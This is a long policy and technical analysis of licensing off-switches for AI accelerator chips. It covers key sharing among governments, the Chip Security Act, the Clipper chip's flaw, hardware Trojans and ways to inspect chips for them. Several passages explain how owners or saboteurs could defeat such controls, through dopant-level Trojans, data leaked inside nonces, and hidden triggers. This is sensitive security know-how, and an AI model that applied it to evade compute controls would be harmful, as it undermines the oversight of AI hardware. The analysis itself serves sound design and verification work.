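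They could instead use a threshold signature. Each holder has a share of one private key, and a set number of holders can jointly calculate an ordinary signature without putting the key together. The block verifies it like any other signature. Cryptographers have published such methods for ECDSA, but the holders' computers have to exchange several messages for each signature. That would be hard at 230,000 signatures a second, the earlier figure for a million chips, but easy at 23 a second, the rate with one signature per chip. The holders also need to create the key together, because a single party that generated it could keep a copy.

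If any k of the n holders can sign, it takes k of them to approve a chip and n − k + 1 to stop every chip by refusing. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so making approval harder makes a shutdown easier. Suppose that each year every holder has a 5% chance of losing its share to a thief and a 5% chance of refusing to sign, all independently (own calculation; the 5% is only an illustration):

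| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that refusals stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 3 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three of three holders to sign prevents almost every theft but lets any one of them block everyone's computing. Requiring three of five limits both problems, provided the holders are independent. If three of the five are in one country, a court there could order them all to sign or to stop signing. The number of governments with power over the holders therefore matters more than the number of holders.

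A government could also refuse strategically rather than at random, withholding its signature to win a concession while the others had only days before their chips' licenses expired. With Petrie's stored-counter blocks, the parties could sign 90 days of licenses in advance and leave them with a neutral party to release during a dispute. But whoever held those licenses could also keep the chips running through an emergency halt.

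### Secure storage and separate batches

The hardware security modules that Petrie recommends limit what an intruder can gain. If the key can't leave the module, an intruder who takes over the server that feeds it can obtain false licenses only while the break-in lasts, and random nonces prevent the intruder from signing any in advance. In the earlier example, one hour of access could fill the counters of smuggled chips once, enough for about 43 hours of work at full speed. If the chips used stored-counter blocks instead, an intruder could sign years of licenses in that hour.

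A module doesn't protect against coercion, because a government can order the module's operators to use it. It doesn't prevent deadlock either, because any holder can leave its module switched off.

Using separate keys for different batches limits the damage from a stolen key. If a million chips came in 100 batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 chips. Petrie's design is meant to prevent breaches that large, so the manufacturer would need more batches, perhaps 1,000. Each new key requires changing at least one of the masks, the patterned plates that factories use to print chips, which could get expensive. The authorizer would also have to store the keys in different places, or one break-in could expose them all.

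Giving each batch of chips its own key makes it easier to cut off one group of owners. If all chips shared a key, an owner who had lost approval could have an approved friend request licenses for their nonces, because the authorizer couldn't tell whose chips the nonces came from. With separate keys, the friend's licenses would fail on the other owner's chips. That helps a regulator, but a country that received its own batch would know that someone could stop its chips without affecting anyone else's. Having separate key holders for each batch would at least keep a dispute among one group of holders from stopping chips in other batches.

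### Locks on nuclear weapons

The closest precedent is probably the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without its code from arming a nuclear weapon. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons stationed with NATO forces. Some of those weapons were on allied bases, and the United States wanted them to be useless to anyone who seized them. Like a security block, the lock leaves the device unusable by default. Designers placed it deep inside the weapon, so that a thief would have to take much of the weapon apart to bypass it.

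The comparison has limits. A weapon needs its code once, while an accelerator needs a new license every few days, so whoever issues the licenses must always be available. The military guards its weapons and would immediately start looking for a stolen one, but an accelerator's owner may be the attacker and have years to work on it undisturbed.

People who depend on a machine may also undermine its lock. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the unlock codes of its Minuteman missiles to all zeros because it worried that real codes would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. An authorizer under pressure from customers could do something similar by approving every request automatically, so that the circuits would work as designed but restrict nobody.

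### Nvidia's case against kill switches

NVIDIA objected in an August 2025 post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., who argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. He thinks the law is right to make companies fix vulnerabilities and shouldn't make them add any. He points to the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which governments and industry worked together to remove after researchers found them. Reber would rather layer several safeguards, so that no single weakness can shut down a system, and offer monitoring software that customers choose to use. He rejects remote wiping of a lost phone as a precedent because the phone's owner controls that feature.

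Much of the post is about switches that someone could operate remotely without the user's knowledge. Petrie's switch would have a public design, and hackers couldn't trigger it with a command because it doesn't accept one. They could still stop chips by attacking the authorizer.

Reber's argument about single points of failure is stronger. Thousands of blocks make it hard for an owner to defeat the switch, but they don't protect the owner from the authorizer, because the same keys control them all. For the customer, the design is as centralized as a single switch unless several parties share control.

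Reber compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Petrie's design is closer to a car that needs a new code from the dealer every few days, which many buyers would like even less.

### What went wrong with the Clipper chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993. The NSA had designed it to encrypt phone calls while letting the police listen with legal authorization. NIST made the scheme a voluntary federal standard in 1994. It worked as follows:

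1. Each chip had its own secret key. NIST and an office of the Treasury Department each kept half of a copy.
2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit field containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key.
3. The receiving chip checked the field with a 16-bit checksum and refused to decrypt the call if the check failed.
4. Police with legal authorization could get both halves of the chip's key, open the field and decrypt the call.

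Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found the flaw in the third step and described it in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). A random field passes a 16-bit checksum about once in 65,536 tries. On a prototype device, finding a field that passed took about 42 minutes on average. A user could keep the strong encryption while sending a field that was useless to the police. The wait was too long for an ordinary phone call but acceptable for files and email.

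NVIDIA says Clipper's flaws could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. The flaw Blaze found let the device's own user escape the government's control, but it didn't let outsiders listen to anyone. The equivalent for an off-switch is an owner who runs a chip without a license. So Clipper is better evidence that controls on a customer's own device are easy to get wrong than that hackers will take them over.

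That mistake is easy to avoid. Forging a 256-bit ECDSA signature should take about 2^128 steps instead of 2^16, unless the weaknesses announced in December change this. Anyone can also study ECDSA, whereas Clipper's cipher was secret. The two agencies held a secret for every Clipper chip, so a thief with both files could have decrypted recorded calls, but the key to an off-switch doesn't reveal anyone's data. Petrie's AES blocks would again require a central file of secrets, although stealing it would only let the thief run chips.

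In other respects, an off-switch imposes more on customers than Clipper did. A Clipper phone kept working if the government lost its half-keys, whereas a chip with an off-switch would stop. Customers could also choose not to buy Clipper devices, and nearly all did. The Justice Department was the only large buyer, and the program had effectively ended by 1996. If the law required off-switches in American accelerators, customers who didn't want them would have to buy from another country.

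### China and the H20

In late July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, met with Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. According to *Nvidia warns of disaster*, the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology."

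The regulator published no technical evidence for either feature, and Nvidia denied that its chips had them. American politicians had been discussing such features, but for future chips. That May, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, had described a planned bill that could prevent chips from starting up in restricted countries, according to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*. Foster said the tracking technology already existed, and Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* cited two sources saying that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips. These claims are evidence that companies could build location tracking, but they don't show that the H20 had either feature.

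Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that, alongside the allegation, Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. The report linked the order to a judgment that Chinese chips had become good enough. China wants to support its own chipmakers in any case, so nobody can say how many sales Nvidia lost to fear of a hidden switch.

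A declared switch under American control would give China a much better reason to refuse the chips. Supporters of export controls might not mind, since they want China to have fewer advanced chips anyway. Losing buyers in India or the Gulf states would be a bigger setback for them.

### Does the Chip Security Act require a kill switch?

As of December 9, 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Foster and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Huizenga's office. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for adding it and other chip measures to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

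The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defense bill on December 8. The bill includes the act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days.

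The wording discussed here comes from Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version offered for the House defense bill in June. Negotiators may have changed details since. Within a year, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a security mechanism for exported AI data-center chips. It must allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to countries such as those under a US arms embargo. The mechanism could be one of several things:

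- regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for
- location checks in which a chip answers a signal from a server at a known place (a signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is near)
- another method that the Secretary finds convincing

None of these stops a chip. The amendment also includes the clause "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only in certain places.)

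The act would not order the Secretary to require a kill switch, but it doesn't clearly forbid one either. The clause would have been much stronger if it had barred the Secretary from requiring one. A separate clause leaves the government's other enforcement powers untouched.

The Secretary would also have to study improved mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorized use of the chips, and could later require them. A Secretary who wanted off-switches could try to rely on that power, and a court might have to decide whether it covers them. Opponents would argue that Congress named kill switches as something it was not asking for, and that every mechanism on the list is a way to detect diversion.

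Commentators have interpreted different versions of the bill differently. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process, which is stricter than the June wording. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* relayed a report that the original bill left open the possibility of remote kill switches.

Even if the Secretary required off-switches, they could not be used to pause AI worldwide, because the act doesn't apply to chips in the United States. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage.

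#### A slow route to stronger mechanisms

The study of improved mechanisms would be due two years after the act passed, with annual updates for three more years. The Secretary could impose new requirements within two years of each study. If the act passes this month, the last deadline would fall around the end of 2033 (own calculation, 2026 + 5 + 2). That is enough time to develop security blocks, by Petrie's estimate for licensing hardware.

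Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the Act's delays. The May 2025 version set a 180-day deadline for the main requirement, and the original *Chip Security Act* (2025) from Bill Huizenga's office called for the study within one year. Rehman also points out that regular inspections give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive, and proposes adding random ones. An off-switch would have the same problem, because regulators would rely on inspections to learn which owners should lose their licenses.

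The study has to estimate how much it would cost to defeat each mechanism on a large scale. That estimate would be useful whatever the Secretary decided. For security blocks, the best public figures on that cost come from an argument on a web forum.

### Is tracking feasible, and does that matter for an off-switch?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says that in private technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this," though they put nothing in writing. His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarized an MIT Technology Review interview.

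Foster is a sponsor of the bill, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. But other evidence also suggests that tracking is feasible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop" and reports working prototypes on H100 chips. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. However, a smuggler would try harder to deceive a tracking system than an ordinary customer would.

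None of this shows that a chipmaker could build a reliable off-switch, because location checks, unlike security blocks, can run in software that the manufacturer can fix later. The trade associations want tracking "validated at a global deployment scale" before it becomes compulsory. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. That reply is fair for software, but demanding long testing is more reasonable for an off-switch, since one mistake could permanently disable every chip of the same model.

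Industry groups have other objections. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the mechanisms could give attackers a way in. The Information Technology Industry Council argues that the chip bills could make American companies less competitive and complicate export policy, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). Supporters such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argue that tracking would help sales because officials who could detect smuggling would approve more exports, so fewer countries would turn to Chinese chips.

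That argument would be harder to defend for an off-switch. A tracker reports a chip's location to the American government but lets the buyer keep using it, while an off-switch makes the buyer's computing depend on continued approval. According to Newsroom America, Foster already plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect.

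### Would approval by several governments help?

Proponents' best answer to the fear of American control is to share the keys among governments. The obvious way to do this is to require every government's signature. That would prevent the United States from approving chips alone, but it could still stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. The requirement therefore doesn't address foreign buyers' main worry, which is being cut off.

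Suppose instead that the United States, China and a neutral body each held a share, and any two could sign a license. Neither country could then stop the other's chips without the neutral body's help. However, China and the neutral body could also license smuggled chips over American objections. The arrangement might suit a treaty that limits both countries, but it would be useless for enforcing US export controls, which depend on the United States being able to refuse a license alone.

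Nvidia's warning about trust therefore applies mainly to a switch that one government controls. Governments that shared the keys would have less reason to fear a sudden shutdown, provided they trusted the neutral body. They would also need to know that the chips accepted only the shared keys, with no hidden one added by the manufacturer.

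## How could anyone check what was built into the chip?

Nobody can yet prove that a finished AI chip matches its design exactly. Independent experts can study the design, and testers can confirm that each chip stops working without a license. But a factory could make a small hidden change, and finding it might require dismantling the chip and imaging every gate. At the speed of the best public study, that would take more than three years for a single H100.

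### What the regulator and the owner want to know

A regulator wants to know whether the switch is present and complete, meaning that every important path has working security blocks and that the blocks accept only the agreed keys. An owner wants to know whether the chip does anything else, such as leaking data or obeying a secret "stop" command. Petrie's design goals cover both concerns. The blocks must keep unauthorized users out, and nobody should be able to use them to stop an honest owner's work, smuggle out data or alter results.

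The owner's question is harder to answer because a leak might need only a handful of gates, which could be anywhere on the die. Sabotage of the switch is easier to find if it has to be done block by block. In the earlier example layout, a saboteur would have to open at least 2,850 of the 10,000 blocks to free even one processor, so an inspector who examined 20 blocks at random would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one of them (own calculation: 1 − 0.715^20). The regulator also has to look for small changes if one of them could open all the blocks together, for instance by turning on a shared test mode.

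Engineers call a hidden, harmful change to a chip a hardware Trojan. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Trojan can leak information, corrupt results or make an accelerator unavailable, and that it can escape factory tests by acting only when something rare triggers it. According to *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013), all the examples known at the time came from academic research, and nobody had found a real one.

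### From source design to keys

A chip starts as source code that describes how it should behave. Design software turns the code into a layout, a map of every transistor and wire. The factory makes masks from the layout, prints the circuits and packages the die with its memory. Someone then installs any keys that the masks don't already contain.

| Stage | What a saboteur could do | Best check |
|---|---|---|
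| Source design | Add a second key, a hidden trigger or a path without blocks | Independent review, simulation and formal proof |
| Layout | Add, remove or rewire gates | Software that compares the layout with the source design |
| Masks | Print a different circuit on every chip | Inspecting the masks, or dismantling one finished chip |
| Fabrication | Alter only some of the chips | Dismantling a random sample |
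| Packaging and shipping | Swap the die or add another one | X-raying the package and testing every chip |
| Key installation | Write the wrong keys or copy secret ones | Test licenses for wrong keys, witnesses for copying |

The simplest way for a manufacturer to betray governments that share control would be to put a second public key in the source code. The blocks would still accept genuine licenses, so ordinary tests would not reveal the extra key. Anyone who read the code carefully would probably find it. But no inspection of a chip can show whether the factory kept a copy of the secrets it wrote into Petrie's AES blocks.

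Many chip designers send their layouts to another company's factory. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that a single person with access to the files could swap a few gates without anyone else at the factory noticing. Designers can make this harder, but probably not impossible. In a contest described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers in four teams tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometer process against three attackers. Even the highly optimized layouts had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

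### Comparing a chip with its layout

To detect changes made after the layout is finished, Petrie proposes dismantling and imaging a sample of chips. The best public test of this is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues used four chips from successively smaller manufacturing processes. They couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so one team member secretly changed the design files instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, 2023). The others then had to find where the chips and the files differed.

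For each chip, the red team made ten changes involving standard cells, the ready-made gates from which designers assemble a chip. Some changes added cells and others replaced them. The blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back, photographed the lowest layers with an electron microscope, and used software to compare each cell with the layout.

| Process | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
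|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms, so a cleaner laboratory should produce fewer.

These chips were tiny compared with an AI accelerator; the 28-nanometer images covered 0.962 square millimeters, while an H100 covers 814. At the same speed and false-alarm rate, checking an H100 with one microscope would take about three and a half years and produce about 300,000 false alarms (own calculation: 36 hours ÷ 0.962 × 814, and 360 ÷ 0.962 × 814). The H100's features are also smaller, so the images would need more detail. The study covered only the lowest layers, so it would have missed a change in the wiring above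 them.

#### Gates that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the images to test whether better microscopes would solve the problem. They compared the patterns of vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. Their method found every Trojan in the original experiment. But some cells with different functions had identical patterns, so even sharper images of this kind would not separate them. There were five such pairs at 28 nanometers, one each at 40 and 90, and none at 65, although some pairs there were very similar.

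Most of these pairs do opposite things. An inverter, which turns a one into a zero, can look the same as a buffer, which passes the one along. Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for a small open-source processor by swapping two such cells. The processor would then treat all software as fully privileged. They simulated the design but didn't manufacture it.

At 40 nanometers, a cell that always outputs a one looks the same as a cell that always outputs a zero. If designers used these cells to hardwire the public key in Petrie's switch, an inspector couldn't read the key from the images. A saboteur who replaced the key would still be caught, because genuine licenses would stop working.

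Designers can avoid using cells that look alike, so that any swap has to involve cells that look different. This increased the 28-nanometer processor's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to be more common on newer processes, but they had no images of a process as advanced as the H100's. A chipmaker could check how common they are from its own cell library, without dismantling a chip.

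### Changes in doping

A factory can also change what a gate does without changing its shape. Chipmakers dope silicon, which means adding traces of other elements to control how it conducts electricity. Becker and colleagues showed that changing the doping could make an inverter always output a one without altering its wires or the outlines of its transistors.

They applied this to the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which uses AES to turn two stored 128-bit random numbers into its output. The Trojan fixes all of one number and 96 bits of the other, leaving only 32 unpredictable bits. The output still passes NIST's statistical tests because AES hides the pattern. It also passes the chip's built-in self-test, which checks only a short checksum, and a saboteur can choose fixed bits that produce the right one.

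In a security block, a Trojan like this would let an owner reuse old licenses, as explained earlier. The authorizer could catch it by recording nonces and checking for repeats. If every block had the same fixed bits, the first repeat would come after about 82,000 nonces on average, which one chip with 10,000 blocks sends in nine renewals (own calculation: √(π/2 × 2^32)). If the fixed bits differed between blocks, the authorizer could compare nonces from the same block on many chips.

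A microscope can also detect differences in doping. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues built a test chip with circuits that differed only in their doping and imaged it with electron and ion beams. Contacts on differently doped areas differed in brightness, so Becker and colleagues were too pessimistic about what inspectors could see. But Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting uniformly good images of this kind across a whole die would be costly and difficult. Even their 28-nanometer chips were about a thousandth the size of an H100.

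### X-rays

Inspectors could use X-rays to look inside a chip without taking it apart. In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) claimed that ptychographic X-ray laminography could detect any hardware Trojan. This method scans a flat chip with an X-ray beam from a large particle accelerator, and a computer reconstructs the layers of wiring.

The sharpest X-ray imaging is far too slow to check a whole AI accelerator. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a resolution of 4 nanometers, but only for a piece of chip less than 5 micrometers wide, cut out with an ion beam. The scan took 40 hours, and an upgrade to the particle accelerator could in theory reduce that to one hour, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). Even at one hour per piece, scanning an H100 would take about 4,700 years (own calculation: 814 mm²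 ÷ 19.6 µm² ≈ 42 million pieces).

Other methods give up some detail for speed or convenience:

- A microscope at Brookhaven National Laboratory makes a 3D image in about an hour, with a resolution under 20 nanometers, according to the Department of Energy's *One Day’s Work in an Hour* (2026). The sample in an earlier one-hour demonstration, described by Gavrilov, Nazaretski and colleagues (2024), in *A Next-Generation Hard X-ray Microscope for Sub-10 nm Imaging*, was 2 micrometers wide and 3 high.
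- Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, did without a particle accelerator. They imaged a small region of a 130-nanometer chip in just over 10 hours. The resolution of 75 to 80 nanometers is much too coarse for an H100, and they had to thin the chip first.
- An early laminography system could image a square 5 micrometers wide in just under a minute, according to Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution*. An H100 would take about 62 years at that speed, but 20 security blocks of Petrie's estimated size would take only about five hours (own calculation).

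Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, who set the 4-nanometer record, agree that X-ray imaging is too slow for inspecting microchips on a large scale. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), they hope to speed it up by using the regular way that factories build chips in layers. X-rays are best at showing metal wiring, so they are also unlikely to reveal a change in doping. And they can damage the chip, which might make it unfit for use even if nobody has cut it open.

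### How many chips would inspectors have to dismantle?

If a saboteur has altered a share f of the chips, a random sample of n chips has a chance of 1 − (1 − f)^n of including at least one. For a 95% chance (own calculation):

| Share of chips altered | Chips to examine | Value at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $900 million |

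The 1% row fits Petrie's goal of protecting against unauthorized use of 10,000 chips, if the manufacturer makes a million. Losing 300 of the million chips would matter little. Imaging all 300 completely would take more than 1,000 years of microscope time at the speed of the 28-nanometer study. Imaging only 20 random blocks on each chip would take about four days, plus the time to prepare the chips (own calculation). Checking those blocks would answer much of the regulator's question but little of the owner's.

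The inspectors also have to recognize the change. If they miss it half the time, as Puschner and colleagues did with replaced cells at 28 nanometers, they need to inspect 598 chips instead of 299. If the altered cells look identical to the correct ones, inspecting more chips won't help.

A saboteur might also hide the altered chips from inspectors by sending them all to one customer. Inspectors should therefore choose the sample themselves, after packaging and from chips on their way to buyers, so that the manufacturer can't prepare unaltered chips for inspection.

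Sampling works badly for an owner with few chips. Someone with 1,000 chips, ten of them altered, would have to destroy about a quarter of them for a 95% chance of finding one. If only one chip were altered, which might be enough to leak an encryption key, the owner would have to destroy 950 for the same chance (own calculation).

### Withholding licenses as a test

A much cheaper test is to run a chip without a license and see whether it computes anything useful. If it does, the switch is missing or broken. Testers can do this on every chip without damaging any.

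But a chip that stops may still have only a few working blocks, since one closed block on a shared path can stop everything. To test each block, the tester has to license all the others and check that work that depends on it fails. In the example layout, the tester could check one block in every processor at once, so testing all 10,000 blocks would take 50 rounds for the processors and 2,800 for the shared paths. At one second per round, that is about 48 minutes per chip (own calculation). This is too slow to do for every chip on an expensive factory tester, but fine for a random sample, which the manufacturer could still sell afterward.

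The test can't find a Trojan that waits for a secret trigger. If the trigger is a particular 128-bit number, testers could try a billion numbers a second for the age of the universe and almost certainly miss it. The test also doesn't show what else the chip does while it has a license.

### Could the nonces carry stolen data?

Well-encrypted data looks random to anyone without the key, so a Trojan could encrypt a password or part of an AI model and send the result as a nonce. The authorizer would sign it and the block would accept the license as usual. Anyone who saw the nonces and had the Trojan's key could read the stolen data. The owner couldn't detect the theft by running statistical tests on the nonces, because good encryption passes them.

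This is especially worrying for data centers that owners have cut off from outside networks to protect military secrets or valuable models. Staff who carried the nonces out would also carry out any stolen data hidden in them. With 10,000 blocks per chip and two renewals a day, 10,000 chips would send out 3.2 gigabytes a day, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in about ten months (own calculation). Petrie's estimate of 10 kilobytes per chip would make this 16 times slower, but a 256-bit encryption key fits into two nonces.

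Blocks with stored counters would mostly prevent nonces from leaking data, because the owner can predict each nonce. After (17, 5), for example, block 17 has to send (17, 6), and any other nonce is a warning sign. The staff could even write the requests themselves, so that no data would have to leave the chip. However, every block would need a counter, because any remaining random nonces could still leak data.

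The design could also keep random nonces. In the scheme with one signature per chip, a computer combines all the nonces into a single hash. The owner could do this on a trusted computer and include a secret random number in one of the spare places. Without access to that number, the Trojan couldn't control the hash, and the hash would reveal nothing about the nonces. But the authorizer would no longer see the individual nonces, so it couldn't look for repeats or count how many blocks the license covered, which would make it harder for the regulator to check the switch.

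Licenses could also carry secret messages into the data center. With ECDSA, the authorizer can make many valid signatures for the same license, and a Trojan could treat one of them as a "stop" command. A signature method with only one valid signature per message would prevent this, because the owner could check each signature before loading it.

None of these measures would stop a Trojan that leaked data some other way. Becker and colleagues also described a Trojan that changes the power use of two gates in an encryption circuit. The circuit still gives correct answers, but someone who knows about the change and measures the circuit's power use can work out the secret key. That person would have to get close to the chip, which is difficult in a guarded data center.

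### Open designs and formal proof

If the manufacturer published the design of the blocks, regulators and owners could study the same code. Publishing it wouldn't help anyone forge licenses, because Petrie's main block contains no secret, but it might help an attacker decide which parts of the circuit to edit.

Outsiders can look for weaknesses in a chip when its design is public. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) did this with one module of NVDLA, a small accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. They used AI to help identify what needed protecting, work out threats and write tests. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 test requests and passed 30 of them to other parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission. That isn't necessarily a flaw in a finished product, because another part of the chip could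 check first. A security block also depends on the rest of the chip, since even a perfect one may protect nothing if data can go around it.

Formal proof can go further than testing. Engineers state a rule, such as "the allowance never rises unless the signature check succeeds," and software proves that the circuit follows it for every possible input, including rare triggers that a test could miss. A security block is small enough to make this realistic for many of its rules. If the block has a counter, engineers could also try to prove that it never sends out anything except its number and count, which is most of what an owner wants to know about it.

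However, a proof about the source code doesn't show that the factory built that circuit. It also covers only the rules that someone thought to write down. Proving that no path bypasses the blocks requires access to the design of the whole accelerator, which a company like Nvidia would want to keep secret. A regulator could review it in confidence, but foreign owners would then have to trust the regulator.

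### Could rival states inspect chips together?

Petrie doesn't say who would do the audits and imaging. If the United States and China both relied on the switch, neither would accept the other's word that the chips were sound. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that states that can't verify each other's compliance may race ahead for fear of falling behind. A joint inspection could work like this:

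1. Both states review the design and keep identical copies of the final layout.
2. After the chips are packaged, each state commits to a secret random number. They reveal the numbers together and use the sum to choose the sample, so neither can steer the choice.
3. Inspectors from both states watch technicians dismantle and image the chips. Each state compares the images with the layout using its own software.
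4. The remaining chips stay under joint seal until delivery.

The first difficulty is settling disputes. If one state says it has found a Trojan, the other may suspect it of faking the evidence, and neither can check again because the inspection destroyed the chip. X-ray imaging that left the chip intact would help a lot, because each state could examine the same chip in its own laboratory.

Secrecy is a harder problem. The layout and images would reveal the chipmaker's trade secrets and help both states attack the chips later. The inspectors could limit this by imaging only the security blocks and a few random areas, but that would make them less likely to find a small Trojan elsewhere. Each state might also fear that the other could hide a change from its laboratories.

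Each state could instead design its own blocks, and the chip could have both kinds on every important path. A Trojan that opened the American blocks would leave the Chinese ones closed, so neither state would have to trust the other's blocks to keep the chip locked. But each would then run thousands of its rival's circuits inside its own data centers, and would have to make sure those circuits did nothing else.

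## What tests should come before reliance, and how long would deployment take?

Nobody should rely on security blocks until independent attackers have spent heavily trying to defeat them on finished chips. Nobody is publicly known to have built an accelerator with these blocks, so such testing is still several steps away. If a chipmaker started work in January 2027, published estimates suggest that chips with the blocks would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then, customers would also own a huge number of chips without them.

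### How ready is the design?

Ansari rated off-switches "requires R&D", the second-lowest step on a four-step scale. Ansari adapted the scale from the readiness levels that engineers use for new technology. The ratings are one person's reading of published work, so they would not reflect any further progress a chipmaker or an intelligence agency may have made in secret.

Ansari thinks off-switches are most useful for enforcing an international treaty, which is also where they would face their strongest opponents. Ansari therefore advises governments to fund the research but not to write laws that assume the hardware already exists, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility. Ansari also cites a warning from the researcher Lennart Heim and two colleagues that centralizing control of computing could entrench existing inequalities of power.

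In August 2024, specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy met to list the open problems. Their report, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, includes these questions about licensing:

- Can the features that make a chip start only with approved firmware also protect licensing from the chip's owner?
- How can anyone check licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips?
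- Should the chip count operations, clock cycles, memory transfers or something else?
- How much use should one license allow, and who should issue it?

Petrie, a coauthor of that report, answers some of these in the security-block design, where each block checks its own licenses and counts its own operations. But the design doesn't settle a more basic problem the report raises, which is that engineers developed most tamper protections for smart cards and other low-power chips and haven't tested them much on chips that draw hundreds of watts.

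The report also expresses little enthusiasm for the general approach. It describes mechanisms that need major changes to an accelerator as less promising, because they could take years to reach production, and favors those that owners can add to existing chips.

### Does the switch have to be unbreakable?

Ansari argues that it doesn't. Ansari divides adversaries into three tiers, with one standard for companies and non-state groups and another for states:

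| Adversary | Likely methods | What the hardware must do |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding fees or reporting rules | Altered firmware, disguised work, flaws in the license check | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| Well-funded non-state groups | Induced faults, measurements of power use or radio emissions | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| States | Circuit editing, reverse engineering, sabotage during manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

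Comparing the cost of cheating with the cost of complying makes sense for a company that could get a license. A smuggler or a banned group can't get one at any price, so the cost of cheating should instead be compared with the cost of getting the same computing power elsewhere. If chips without blocks are available for $30,000, nobody will spend $100,000 to unlock a blocked chip. A lack of attacks in the first few years would therefore be weak evidence that the blocks were secure, because the likely attackers could still buy older chips.

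#### Leaving evidence

The standard for states comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect the diversion of nuclear material rather than make it impossible. CNAS similarly thinks tamper-evident chips could be secure enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.

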